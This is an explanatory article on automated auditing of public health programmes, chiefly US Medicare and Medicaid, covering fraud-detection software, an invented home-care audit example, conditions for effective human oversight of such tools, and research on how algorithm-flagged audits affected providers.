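# Automated auditing and professional judgement in public health programmes

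## What is an automated audit of a public health programme?

An automated audit of a public health programme is a check on payments to health providers in which software selects the payments to examine and sometimes helps to judge them. A provider is a doctor, hospital, clinic or agency that bills the programme, and a claim is its request for payment for a service given to a patient. The audit considers the treatment itself only where the rules make payment depend on what the patient needed.

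Most of the research on such audits comes from two American programmes, Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare is the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, while Medicaid is the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. Australia's Medicare is a separate scheme that subsidises care for the whole population.

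### Paying first and checking later

A claim identifies only the patient, the provider, the dates and the service, which it describes in codes that determine the price. Medicare pays home-care agencies for each 30-day period at a rate that CMS adjusts for the patient's condition, and will continue to do so in 2027, according to Home Health Care News' *CMS Finalizes 2027 Home Health Medicare Payment Rule With 2.4% Rate Increase* (2026). The nurse's notes and doctor's orders, which would show whether the patient qualified for the care, stay in the agency's files.

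Computers can check a claim instantly, but a person has to read the records behind it. Reading them all before payment would require an enormous staff and delay payments to providers by months. Programmes therefore pay most claims that pass the automatic checks, and auditors later request the records for a small share of them. American officials call this "pay and chase".

Auditors look primarily for improper payments, which are payments that the programme should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, whether or not anyone was dishonest. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, also counts payments for which there is too little information to determine whether they were proper. In Medicaid, insufficient documentation accounted for 77 per cent of the $37.39 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025, and CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet*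 (2026) describes such cases as generally not indicative of fraud. For example, a home-care agency that made every visit on its claim but lost the doctor's signed order may well have received an improper payment.

Fraud requires dishonesty. The Australian government defines it as dishonestly obtaining a benefit, or causing a loss, by deception or other means, according to a 2026 audit by the country's national audit office, the ANAO. In the same framework, "non-compliance" is any failure to meet an obligation, including an unintentional one. CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2026), the rulebook for US Medicare's auditors, lists examples of fraud that include billing for appointments the patient missed and the "gang visit", in which a doctor calls at a nursing home and bills for twenty visits without treating anyone in particular.

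Improper payments are easy to confuse with fraud because the sums are so large. CMS's estimate for traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, was $33.96 billion for fiscal year 2026, or 7.32 per cent, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). CMS states that the figure does not measure fraud. The estimate is also based on earlier claims, from July 2024 to June 2025.

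Auditors recover only a fraction of estimated non-compliance. An independent review in 2023 put provider non-compliance in Australia's Medicare at A$1.5 billion to A$3 billion. The ANAO reports that the health department raised about A$53.5 million in debts from some 7,500 confirmed cases in 2024–25, a total that also covers medicines and children's dentistry. Agencies turn to software largely because they hope to narrow this gap.

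### Who audits

In the United States CMS hands much of the work to private companies, each with its own task.

| Auditor | What it does |
|---|---|
| Paying agency | Sets the rules and supervises the contractors. In Australia the health department also investigates providers itself. |
| Medicare Administrative Contractor (MAC) | Pays claims, screens complaints, teaches providers the rules, recovers overpayments and handles the first appeal. |
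| Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) | Searches claims that Medicare has already paid for overpayments and underpayments, in return for a share of what it corrects. |
| Unified Program Integrity Contractor (UPIC) | Investigates suspected fraud, waste and abuse in Medicare and Medicaid. |
| Inspector general | Investigates fraud, can bar providers from federal programmes, and audits the programmes themselves. |
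| National audit office | Examines how well the government's own agencies do all this, and reports to the legislature. |

The UPICs replaced the Zone Program Integrity Contractors (ZPICs), which appear in most of the older research. Koreff, Weisner and Sutton (2021), in *Data Analytics (Ab)Use in Healthcare Fraud Audits*, report that the change merged the ZPICs' work with that of their Medicaid counterparts, and that every new contract went to a firm that already held a ZPIC contract. Evidence about the older contractors is therefore still somewhat relevant to the current ones.

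When a UPIC finds an overpayment, it refers the case to the MAC, which collects the money, according to *Unified Program Integrity Contractor (UPIC)*, a guide from Noridian, one of the MACs. A provider may therefore receive a decision from one company and a demand for repayment from another.

### Four kinds of tool

Each of the tools produces flags, which mark claims or providers as worth examining. A flag is different from a finding, which is an auditor's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a payment was proper.

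The oldest tool is the fixed payment rule, which checks a claim against a condition set in advance. Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian Medicare claims, runs them through such rules and states that it uses no AI to process them. In the United States, CMS's Fraud Prevention System, a data-analysis tool in use since 2011, has a rule that flags any claim with a patient number reported stolen. An auditor can read a rule and see why it flagged or refused a claim. Some rules refuse payment with no person involved, so the judgement is that of whoever wrote the rule.

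Outlier statistics compare a provider with its peers. Koreff and colleagues describe how the Fraud Prevention System can flag a provider that bills more services in a day than 99 per cent of providers in the region. A cut-off like this would flag one provider in a hundred even if every provider in the region were honest. Unusual figures can also have ordinary causes. One hospice in the same study was audited because its patients lived longer than the six months that hospice rules anticipate.

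Models trained on past cases search for combinations of features that earlier frauds had in common. The Fraud Prevention System uses such models alongside network analysis, which traces links such as an address or telephone number shared with a known offender. Because the trained models learn from frauds that auditors caught, they may miss a scheme that nobody has yet detected.

An auditor cannot always infer much about what a tool detects from the label "AI". Australia's health department built six detection models, one of which used machine learning from July 2024 until December 2025. The department then replaced machine learning in that model with standard statistics to detect the same claiming behaviour, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

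Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can search and summarise documents. In a sixty-page home-care file, for example, a language model could mark every passage about the patient's ability to leave the house, or check whether the file contains a doctor's signed order. The other tools work mainly on claims data and help to decide where auditors look, whereas a language model works on the evidence that reviewers use to reach their findings. It can miss or misread a page, and a reviewer who relies on its summary without opening the file has no way to notice the error.

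### One home-care agency, from claim to appeal

Professional judgement means applying training, standards and scepticism to the facts of a case that no rule fully settles. The example below shows how often an audit requires it. The example follows the steps of a Medicare audit by a UPIC, but the agency, Tarn Lane Home Health, and the sums are invented.

In one year Tarn Lane submits 1,200 claims, each covering a 30-day period and worth about $2,000. Its billing has tripled since the year before. The UPIC's software compares growth rates among home-care agencies in the state and flags Tarn Lane because its rate is near the top. No one has looked at Tarn Lane yet, but the flag already reflects the judgement of the analyst who chose the peer group, the comparison period and the cut-off.

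The next step is triage, which CMS calls screening. The UPIC must finish it within 45 calendar days. A screener may check the agency's enrolment, ask the MAC about earlier reviews, interview patients or visit the premises. She must decide whether the growth has an innocent explanation and, if not, how urgent the case is. The manual gives priority to cases involving harm to patients, fraud across several states or large sums, among others. Tarn Lane in fact grew because it took over the patients of a competitor that closed. The screener would have learned this from a telephone call, but she does not make one and passes the case on.

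An investigator now requests the records for 50 claims. He chooses the period and the sample, which both affect the rest of the audit. He also considers a payment suspension, which would withhold the agency's payments during the investigation of suspected fraud. Under the manual, a UPIC should have reliable evidence of fraud before taking such a step. He decides against it because a growth rate is poor evidence of fraud and a small agency without income may be unable to pay its nurses.

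The records go to a reviewer, who examines the flagged case. The reviewer may be an auditor, a nurse, a doctor or a certified medical coder, and programme rules reserve some decisions for people with particular qualifications. In this example, the reviewer is a nurse. Medicare covers home care only for patients who are "homebound", meaning that leaving the house takes considerable and taxing effort. One file is for a man with heart failure whose therapist noted in the third week that he had walked to the corner shop. To apply the rule, the nurse has to judge from the notes whether he had recovered enough to lose his entitlement or whether the walk had left him exhausted for two days.

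She finds 10 of the 50 payments improper, six for missing paperwork and four because the patients do not seem to have been homebound. Ten payments of $2,000 come to $20,000, an average overpayment of $400 per sampled claim. The UPIC then extrapolates, using the sample to estimate the overpayment on all 1,200 of the agency's claims. Multiplying $400 by 1,200 gives $480,000, though real estimates also have to allow for sampling error. The nurse's decision about the walk to the shop concerned a single $2,000 payment, but it has cost Tarn Lane $48,000.

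The MAC begins recovering the money. If the investigator had found signs of deception, he could have referred the case to the inspector general for possible prosecution, or CMS could have revoked Tarn Lane's right to bill Medicare. Deciding whether a run of bad paperwork amounts to deception again takes judgement, and increasingly so does deciding when the trouble began. Home Health Care News reports that the payment rule for 2027 allows CMS to backdate a revocation to the day non-compliance started.

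Tarn Lane appeals, first to the MAC. Later appeals can go to an administrative law judge, who reviews the case afresh. Tarn Lane produces two of the missing orders and a letter from the heart patient's doctor, and it wins on all three claims. The estimate falls by $144,000, to $336,000.

The software flagged Tarn Lane for growth that had a harmless cause. The review still found improper payments, so the case is not a false positive, which is a flagged claim or provider that proves to be in order. An agency that counted the case as a success for the growth statistic would be crediting the tool with a finding that was close to luck.

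### Overriding the tool

An override is a reviewer's decision against the tool. A reviewer can protect providers from false positives by clearing a case that the tool flagged, as the screener could have done with Tarn Lane. She can also protect the programme from problems the tool misses by pursuing a case it did not flag, but this is harder because reviewers who receive only flagged cases seldom see the others.

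In its manual, CMS tells UPICs to pursue leads from interviews, the news media and industry conferences as well as from data analysis. When a UPIC concludes that a matter does not involve potential fraud, waste or abuse, it must close the matter or pass it to a more suitable body.

Reviewers can also err in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount that output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Researchers who have done field studies of American healthcare audits have called for a balance between algorithms and professional judgement, but an agency cannot achieve that balance simply by urging its staff to trust the software more or to trust it less.

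Human-in-the-loop review requires a person to examine a case before the tool's output takes effect. This does not guarantee effective oversight, since a reviewer who glances at each flag and clicks "agree" meets the requirement. Effective oversight requires people who have the information, skill, time, authority and motive to correct the tool, and whose corrections improve the results.

### What effective oversight requires of a job

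The most useful account of these requirements is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The paper covers AI systems in general, but each condition applies readily to the terms of an auditor's employment.

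Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A reviewer has causal power if she can close a flagged case or open an unflagged one and the decision holds. If her supervisor routinely reverses such decisions, or the same flag returns the next month, she has only a pseudo-option. She also needs a way to tell the analysts that a cut-off is producing nonsensical results.

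Epistemic access means that decision-makers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The nurse in the Tarn Lane case would need the reason for the flag, the complete patient file, the payment rules in force on the date of the visit, the agency's own explanation, and enough clinical training to interpret a therapist's note. Her knowledge need not be perfect, but acquiring it takes time, so time pressure can undermine this condition even when every document is available.

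In this account, a person has self-control if they can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through with it. That takes sustained attention. The paper's example is a person who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that the mind wanders. A nurse who spends her day confirming a model's marks on nearly identical files has much the same problem. She needs a manageable caseload and some variety in her work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and the psychology of work, also connects self-control with autonomy and a stimulating task.

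Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. An auditor should aim to do what CMS's manual calls paying claims correctly, which sometimes means recovering nothing from the provider. An employer that profits from recoveries may push the auditor towards recovering money anyway, and so may smaller pressures such as paperwork. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let an output stand when they doubt they could explain the override well. If an office requires a written reason for clearing a flag but not for upholding it, agreeing with the system is easier than overriding it.

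The paper leaves open how much of each condition is enough, since the answer depends on the setting. But it firmly concludes that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, an agency that gives its reviewers two minutes a file and no real power to disagree cannot hold them responsible for the errors they let through, even though their names are on the findings.

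## What do automated tools add to an auditor's work?

Medicare pays more than one billion claims a year from over 1.4 million providers, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. If a nurse needed half an hour to read each claim's file, reading them all would take more than 250,000 nurses working full time. Software can compare every claim with the payment rules and with the other claims. Without it, auditors would have to rely on complaints, random samples or the largest bills.

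Some overbilling also cannot be detected from any single file. Suppose a hospital records a severe complication for a third of its pneumonia patients, while similar hospitals record one for a tenth. Each chart may contain a doctor's note that appears to support the billing code, so a nurse who reviewed ten charts would have little reason to object. An auditor can see that the proportion is unusual only by comparing thousands of claims from many hospitals.

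Supporters of automation also point to consistency and speed. Software applies the same test to the last claim of the day as to the first, and it can do so before the programme pays out. The evidence that software detects patterns is stronger than the evidence for either of these benefits.

### How one detector ranks hospitals

*Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2025) ranked 2,207 American hospitals by how suspicious their Medicare billing looked. The ranking used 7.3 million claims from 2017, worth about $80 billion, and the patients' medical histories from the five years before.

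The detector's designers made it "unsupervised", meaning not trained on past fraud cases, because those cases reflect the investigators' choice of targets. They assume that hospitals mostly bill like their peers, and that a departure from this is more suspicious when it earns the hospital more money.

Hospital staff record each patient's diagnoses and procedures in detailed codes, which software uses to place the whole stay in a billing group with a fixed price. Spinal fusion, for example, has one group for patients with major complications and a cheaper one for patients without them. A hospital can therefore raise its income by recording a more serious diagnosis than the patient has, a practice known as upcoding. Shekhar and colleagues built three detectors, which examine the codes, the billing groups and the total spending.

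The coding detector counts how often each hospital used each diagnosis and procedure code, which gives more than 40,000 figures per hospital. It spreads part of each count to codes with similar descriptions, because a hospital could get a higher price by swapping one code for a similar one. Upcoding probably affects only a few codes at a time, so five algorithms search small sets of codes for hospitals that differ from the majority, and each produces its own ranking.

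The peer detector compares each hospital with others like it. It draws up the peer group twice, once from the services the hospitals provide and once from their patients' chronic conditions. It then calculates how much more the hospital costs Medicare per claim because it uses a different mix of billing groups:

Excess spending = the sum, over all billing groups, of price × (hospital's share of claims − peers' share of claims)

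A hypothetical hospital has only two billing groups, priced at $10,000 and $6,000. It places 60 per cent of its patients in the more expensive group, while its peers place 40 per cent there. Its average claim therefore exceeds its peers' by $10,000 × 0.2 minus $6,000 × 0.2, or $800.

The spending detector uses regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors on one outcome. It estimates how much Medicare's payments for each patient in 2017 depended on the patient's medical history and how much they depended on the hospitals the patient visited. A hospital's score is the extra spending that its patients' histories do not explain. A bad accident may explain one patient's high costs, but accidents are unlikely to explain why a hospital's patients cost more than expected all year.

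These methods yield eight rankings, five from the coding detector, two from the peer detector and one from the spending detector. The researchers merge them by instant-runoff voting, treating each ranking as a ballot. A hospital that comes first on a majority of ballots takes the top place. If no hospital has a majority, the one with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to their next choice, until one hospital has a majority. The researchers then remove the winner and repeat the count to fill each lower place. An investigator can also trace a hospital's final rank back to the codes and billing groups that contributed most to it.

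### Checking the ranking against fraud cases

To test the ranking, Shekhar and colleagues collected thousands of Justice Department press releases about Medicare cases and marked every hospital named in them. The department had named about 1 in 12 hospitals nationwide. It had named 21 of the detector's top 50, or 42 per cent, which is 4.9 times the rate expected from random selection. The gain is smaller further down the list and averages about twofold across the whole list.

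The other 29 hospitals in the top 50 are not necessarily false positives. The Justice Department lacks the staff and information to pursue every fraud, and it relies heavily on insiders to report them. Of the 449 press releases that named hospitals in the data, 55 per cent mentioned a whistleblower and only 3 per cent contained the word "data". A hospital could overbill for years without appearing in a press release if none of its employees came forward. The researchers therefore treat 21 as a minimum. Only an audit could establish whether any of the other 29 overbilled.

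The fivefold gain is also uncertain. In the top 50, it fell to 1.4 times when the researchers repeated the analysis on emergency patients, who have less choice of hospital. It fell to threefold when they excluded patients with any coverage from Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, because those patients' medical histories may be incomplete. A match with a press release does not confirm the particular anomaly either, since the case might have concerned kickbacks for referrals. Hospital size may also explain some of the overlap, because the top-ranked hospitals tend to treat more patients than average and large hospitals have more employees who might report fraud.

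Even a perfect detector would miss some overbilling. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing hospitals cannot reveal a fraud that all of them commit. The detector also uses data only on admitted patients, so it cannot show whether a hospital admits too many people.

### A risk score that investigators can take apart

CMS held a competition, the Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off, to find explainable AI, meaning tools that give reasons for their flags. It wanted the AI to reduce manual work "while maintaining human oversight and interpretability", as it wrote in a white paper. The consulting firm Milliman won, and CMS plans to use its tool, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection*.

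Milliman's tool combines anomalies in a provider's behaviour, finances and links with other providers into a single risk score. Investigators can break the score down to see what raised it. Adam Hearn, a data scientist at Milliman, told GovCIO Media & Research that a doctor with high costs may have sicker patients, and that a tool unable to recognise this could produce false positives. Milliman claims that its tool produces fewer of them, but the GovCIO report cites no published figures to support this.

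The breakdown would still help a reviewer. If she could see that a high score came mainly from the cost of each patient, she would know to check how ill the patients were before requesting any files. But the tool prioritises providers that combine unusual patterns with high billing, so she might never review a small agency with very poor records.

### What auditing saves

A better list of suspects is useful only if auditing them does some good. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied this in Medicare's recovery audits, which four private firms carried out, each in its own region of the country. In 2011 Medicare allowed the firms to start reclaiming payments for unnecessary hospital stays. Some firms audited far more aggressively than others, and audit rates changed sharply at the borders between regions.

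Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border, before and after 2011. A troubled hospital might attract audits and lose patients for the same reason, which would distort the comparison, so she estimated each hospital's exposure to audits from the audit rate at other hospitals in its state. Raising the share of admissions audited by one percentage point reduced admissions by about 2 per cent. The fall was largest among short stays, which policymakers had already criticised as wasteful, and it persisted after Medicare scaled the audits back.

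The savings depend on how much of the reclaimed money Medicare kept. In 2014 it offered to return part of this money to hospitals that dropped their appeals, so Shi calculated the savings under two assumptions.

| | Medicare returned 68 per cent of reclaimed payments | Medicare kept all reclaimed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's savings per dollar spent on audits | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings due to deterrence | 89 per cent | 72 per cent |
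| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

Deterrence here means that hospitals stopped admitting some patients, so Medicare never received claims for them. If Medicare returned 68 per cent of the payments it recovered, it kept only about $2.60 for each dollar spent. Policymakers considered only recovered payments when judging whether the programme was worth its cost, so they overlooked most of the benefit.

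Hospitals' administrative costs rose when the audits expanded, but the increase lasted only about a year. Shi attributes most of it to one-off investments, including software that checks a patient's records against the insurer's rules while doctors are deciding whether to admit the patient. The audits thus led some hospitals to automate their own checks.

Shi tested whether the lost admissions harmed patients by using a 2013 rule that exempted stays spanning two midnights from medical necessity audits. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to qualify for the exemption than those who arrived just before, so they faced a higher risk of audit. In Florida hospitals, admissions of after-midnight patients fell by 1.7 per cent relative to those of before-midnight patients. Most of the patients affected stayed in hospital for observation instead of going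 home. They were no more likely to return within thirty days, even in the group of moderately ill patients whose chance of admission fell by a quarter. This is some evidence that the lost admissions were of low value, although return visits are an imperfect measure of health and the Florida data did not record deaths.

These results measure the value of auditing and give little evidence about the value of algorithms. The firms used their own software to flag claims, and in 95 per cent of hospital audits a person, typically a nurse or a medical coder, then read the records. Shi compared more auditing with less, but did not compare files chosen by software with files chosen in some other way, so her study does not show that the software produced the $24.

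The study shows how much the reviewers contributed. In 2011 they found no error in 57 per cent of the cases they read, an overpayment in 37 per cent and an underpayment in 6 per cent. If Medicare had reclaimed every flagged payment without a review, most of its demands would have been wrong according to the reviewers' findings.

### How consistent are people?

A fair test would compare a tool with real reviewers, who also make mistakes and disagree. Researchers could measure that disagreement by giving the same files to several nurses or coders separately and counting how often their findings differ. Shi's study did not do this, but its comparisons of broadly similar hospitals on either side of state borders show how much a hospital's audit rate depended on which firm audited it. One Oklahoma hospital had 1.44 per cent of its admissions audited, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas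 averaged 5.42 per cent.

This is only indirect evidence about human judgement, because it concerns how often the firms opened an audit, and two reviewers might still have agreed on every file. Software may have caused some of the difference. Shi suggests that a firm might train one algorithm on its whole region, so that the flags at one hospital would partly reflect billing elsewhere. Another possible reason she mentions is the firms' backgrounds, since one was mainly a debt collector and another a healthcare data company.

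Similar hospitals can still face very different scrutiny under automated auditing, because each firm may consistently apply a different algorithm. A consistent tool also repeats its mistakes. A wrongly coded payment rule will affect every claim it covers until someone corrects it, whereas a tired nurse may misread only one chart. To know how much consistency a tool adds, an agency would need to measure how often its own reviewers disagree.

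### Stopping a claim before payment

Speed matters most when a provider may disappear with the money. The consultancy Guidehouse describes a centre at CMS where lawyers, analysts and investigators meet to review leads from data and decide whether to suspend a provider's payments or examine its claims before paying them. Software has to find the leads early enough for these decisions to be useful.

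Mathematica's *Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Enhancing Medicare Prepayment Reviews* describes screening that stops a risky claim so that a person can examine it, whereas a fixed payment rule refuses a claim outright. Screening suits doubtful cases better because a reviewer can still look at the records. However, it delays payment to honest providers whose claims are stopped.

Automated tools can screen a claim almost instantly. Health at Scale, which sells such a tool, typically returns a result in less than 200 milliseconds, according to Healthcare IT News' *At UMich, AI-based fraud, waste and abuse system aims to cut costs*. That figure comes from the vendor and measures only the software's response time. A reviewer who stops the claim may still need days to obtain the patient's records.

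Perros and colleagues tested Health at Scale's technology in *Reducing Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Through Real-Time AI-Based Screening* (2024). The study covered more than 2.6 million claims for over 276,000 members of employers' health plans from July 2022 to March 2023, according to Personify Health, which administered the plans. The study was prospective, which is generally a harder test than running a tool on old claims, because the tool's designers cannot adjust it to fit known results. But employers' plans mainly cover people of working age and their families, so a tool that works well for them might flag the heavy medical needs of an ordinary Medicare patient as an anomaly.

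Minnesota has introduced this kind of screening in Medicaid. Optum, the state's contractor, reports that since late October 2025 the first phase has identified over $52.3 million in direct recoveries for clear policy violations in 14 high-risk services. This total comes from claims the state had already paid, so it excludes any payments that screening stopped in advance. It is the amount Optum considers recoverable, and providers may still contest it.

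### AERO and the unread audit reports

Language models can also help auditors by reading reports that people have left unread. On 21 May 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, launched the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative, or AERO. It uses ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyse audit reports from all 50 states, according to the Associated Press' *The Trump administration expands its use of AI in the hunt*. The reports go back at least five years.

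AERO examines "single audits" rather than individual claims. HHS describes a single audit as a combined check of an organisation's accounts and its compliance with programme rules. States, local governments, universities and charities must have one if they spend $1 million or more of federal money in a year. An auditor might report, for instance, that a state Medicaid agency failed to check whether its providers were eligible. AERO's staff could then use the software to see whether the same failure appears in later reports.

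The department had evidently neglected this tedious work. Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, told the Associated Press that an audit typically "lands with a thud and no one does anything about it". In its announcement, HHS said that some serious weaknesses had persisted for five years or more and that hundreds of grantees had not submitted their audits. Organisations that fail to act could have payments frozen, lose a grant or be barred from future awards.

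Officials have disclosed little about how they check the software's work. When the Associated Press asked about safeguards against AI mistakes, Chiarello replied that officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information. This is at best a partial answer, because although public reports make it easier for a state to show that the software has misread one, somebody still has to compare the output with the original. The department's announcement contains no error rate or procedure for such a check. The Associated Press also noted that the administration had admitted a major mistake in data it used to help justify an investigation of New York's Medicaid programme, though the report does not attribute that mistake to AI.

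An earlier HHS tool, the *AI Audit Resolution Assistant*, was meant to help auditors at one of the department's agencies deal with single audits faster. The department planned to judge it by the increase in the number of audits assigned to each auditor, a measure by which a tool that encouraged auditors to skim would count as an improvement.

AERO began with letters to all 50 governors and state treasurers. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS launches AI-powered audit crackdown on states, grantees* reports that the letters set no deadline for corrective action and that Chiarello plans to expand oversight to Medicare as the programme develops. The department has said it is too early to estimate the savings.

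National Law Review's *HHS's AERO Initiative* (2026) argues that there is no public evidence that AERO has the bias testing or human oversight that the department's own standards require. It advises hospitals to request the methodology and validation studies before responding to any letter. The article advocates for hospitals, and a lack of public evidence does not prove that no checks exist. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework* reports that the department's inspector general opened an audit of its AI governance in July. The audit covers AI tools across the department and will examine controls on transparency and accountability, among other things.

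### From an anomaly to an improper payment

An unusual billing pattern may or may not reflect improper payments. In the study by Shekhar and colleagues, codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were the strongest predictor of a high ranking. A hospital that records sepsis twice as often as its peers may be upcoding ordinary infections, or it may receive the sickest patients from smaller hospitals nearby. Or its doctors may test for sepsis more carefully, in which case the peers could be missing cases and billing too little.

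The detector cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because it ranks hospitals and does not mark individual claims as wrong. An auditor would have to judge from the charts whether each patient's symptoms and test results justified the diagnosis. If they did not, she would have to determine which code was correct and what Medicare should have paid for it. The overpayment is the difference between that amount and what Medicare did pay, which might be zero for some patients because both codes carry the same price.

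Shekhar and colleagues state that the detector's explanations cannot serve as legal-standard evidence of fraud, and they recommend using them as a starting point for audits and claim reviews.

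## What happened when Medicare contractors audited by algorithm?

The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 required Medicare to use predictive software to identify improper claims and avoid paying them. In response, CMS built the Fraud Prevention System and started it on 30 June 2011. The system covered the whole country in its first year, sooner than the law required, according to CMS (2012), the agency's first report to Congress on the system.

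The system analyses claims in traditional Medicare using fixed rules, outlier statistics, network analysis and models trained on past frauds. Some of the rules, called edits, refuse claims automatically. One edit refuses doctors' claims that misstate where treatment took place in a way that raises the payment. The edits denied nearly 324,000 claims in 2016 and saved more than $20.4 million, according to the trade publication HealthPayerIntelligence. The saving averaged about $63 a claim, too little to justify having a reviewer check each one.

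Other suspicious patterns became leads for human investigators. In the system's early years these went to the ZPICs, four private firms that covered seven zones of the country and preceded the UPICs. A ZPIC could look beyond the flagged claims for any pattern of fraud. It could then close the audit, seek repayment or recommend that CMS suspend the provider's Medicare payments. The first year's leads resulted in 536 new investigations. However, CMS had not connected the system to its payment software by the end of 2012, according to Policy & Medicine's *CMS Working on Predictive Modeling System to Combat Fraud* (2013).

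GAO's *Medicare* (2017), a review of the software, found that its leads accounted for about 20 per cent of CMS's fraud investigations in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. The contractors also investigated leads from other sources, such as whistleblowers. Officials told GAO that the software helped them find and triage suspects faster but did not shorten investigations, because gathering evidence took as long as before.

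### Unusual care that looked like fraud

Koreff and colleagues studied these audits from the providers' side. Between 2015 and 2019 they interviewed 40 people, mostly owners and senior executives of organisations that a ZPIC had audited, and obtained government documents through freedom of information requests. CMS never disclosed the basis of its algorithms, despite repeated requests, so the researchers had to rely largely on what auditors had told providers about why the software flagged them.

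One chief executive recalled an auditor asking why a home-care agency's revenue had risen from about $270,000 in one year to almost $2 million in the next. The agency was new and had operated for only about four months of the first year, so its monthly revenue had risen about two and a half times, while its annual revenue had risen sevenfold. The auditor said the increase was far above the national average for home care. When the chief executive asked what the average was, the auditor replied that there was no published figure.

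Another chief executive attributed an audit to the provider's unusually low costs. Its patients received care for less than 80 days on average, compared with about 340 days across the county. An auditor had reason to ask about such a short average, which could equally mean that the provider was discharging patients too early or that they were recovering quickly. A reviewer would need to know what happened to the patients afterwards to tell which.

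Hospices are a harder case. Medicare's hospice benefit is for patients whom doctors expect to die within six months if the illness runs its normal course. A long average stay may mean that a hospice is enrolling people who are not dying. It may also mean that patients improved once they had the right medication, oxygen and diet, as one hospice's finance chief explained. A reviewer should ask whether the doctor's forecast was reasonable when it was made, and can judge that only from notes written at the time. One hospice in the study began to refuse certain patients after an auditor treated its average stay as a sign of fraud.

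Network analysis also affected providers that were not under suspicion. Some home-care agencies lost payment for patients referred by a suspected doctor. One administrator recalled an auditor saying, "it's not about you, it's about the doctors". The referrals were a good reason to check whether those patients needed care, but they did not show that the agencies' claims were improper.

The contractors also found questionable billing. WakeMed, a hospital group, had classified many patients as inpatients, a status that indicates an overnight stay, although they had not stayed overnight. One chief executive in the study credited the auditors with removing many fraudsters but thought they had since started "digging too deep".

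In the disputed cases, the main weakness was what happened after the flag. Several providers said an auditor could have cleared up the anomaly by asking them about it, but that they either had no chance to explain or received no satisfactory response. The new home-care agency's opening date, for example, would have been enough to explain its flag. Koreff and colleagues suggest that auditors discuss possible reasons for a flag before acting on it.

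An audit could severely harm a provider even before any finding. One owner said a contractor had placed all of the agency's claims under review before payment and warned that this could continue "forever". Larger companies could move patients to another of their Medicare billing numbers, according to one chief executive, but a small agency usually had only one. People from more than three-quarters of the organisations either knew of providers that had declared bankruptcy during an audit or feared that their own organisation would.

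Koreff and colleagues conclude that the software gave auditors a justification for abusing their power. To check whether the providers were simply resentful, they looked at how the same people talked about other government auditors, and found that they spoke positively. This doesn't fully rule out resentment, because the other audits may have threatened the providers' income much less. The researchers interviewed no contractors, whose files might have contained reasons for suspicion that the providers never saw. Some audits may also have begun with a complaint, since the system supplied only about a fifth of the leads for investigations.

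### Former police officers and clinical charts

Koreff, Baudot and Sutton (2023) argue in *Exploring the Impact of Technology Dominance on Audit Professionalism* that software allowed contractors to staff audits with "paraprofessionals", people without a professional auditor's full training, who then deferred to the technology. Their working paper, *How Auditees Experience Data Analytics Driven Audits*, draws on 36 interviews with people at audited providers. These probably overlap with the 40 in the earlier study, since in both sets the shortest interview lasted 31 minutes and one participant declined to be recorded. It would therefore be unwise to count them as 76 separate accounts.

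Several participants said their auditors were former police officers. One executive had run background checks on an audit team and reported finding a disbarred financial planner, an accountant who had lost his licence and a group of former officers. He wanted to know how non-clinicians could evaluate clinical charts.

The researchers checked this complaint against 180 LinkedIn profiles of people working for the contractors. Only 16 per cent listed a background in healthcare, and many more listed one in law enforcement. Fewer than 14 per cent listed a general fraud examiner's certificate, fewer than 4 per cent listed one in healthcare fraud, and one person was a certified public accountant. The sample was not random, people may leave qualifications off their profiles, and the profiles don't show who read the charts. A former detective may be the right person to interview a witness about forged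 signatures, as long as someone with clinical training decides whether the patient needed the treatment.

According to the participants, the auditors mostly looked for faults in the paperwork. One provider used an electronic signature system that automatically printed the date beside the doctor's name. The auditors denied the claims because the system, rather than the doctor, had dated the order. The participant who described the case maintained that Medicare accepted such signatures. If so, the auditors were applying their own rule and could have corrected the mistake by checking Medicare's rules.

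Some participants also accused the contractors of extrapolating from the wrong sample. The method works if the reviewed claims represent the rest, but participants said that auditors had used claims the software selected as high-risk. Suppose an agency submits 1,000 claims and the software marks 100 as risky. If 40 of those and 45 of the other 900 are improper, the agency has 85 improper claims. An auditor who applied the risky claims' 40 per cent error rate to the whole agency would estimate 400. One participant said that an extrapolation failed during an appeal partly because the contractor's calculation could not be reproduced.

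Appeals reduced some demands almost to nothing. One executive reported that a demand for $1.56 million fell to $622, and another participant said a judge cut a demand to about $1,500, less than 3 per cent of the original. In the 2021 study, Koreff and colleagues describe reductions of 95 to 100 per cent as "not unusual", but they do not count them. They found some participants through lawyers and consultants, whose clients are probably more likely than most providers to have contested a finding. No participant had been found guilty of fraud, and all the penalties they reported were for insufficient documentation.

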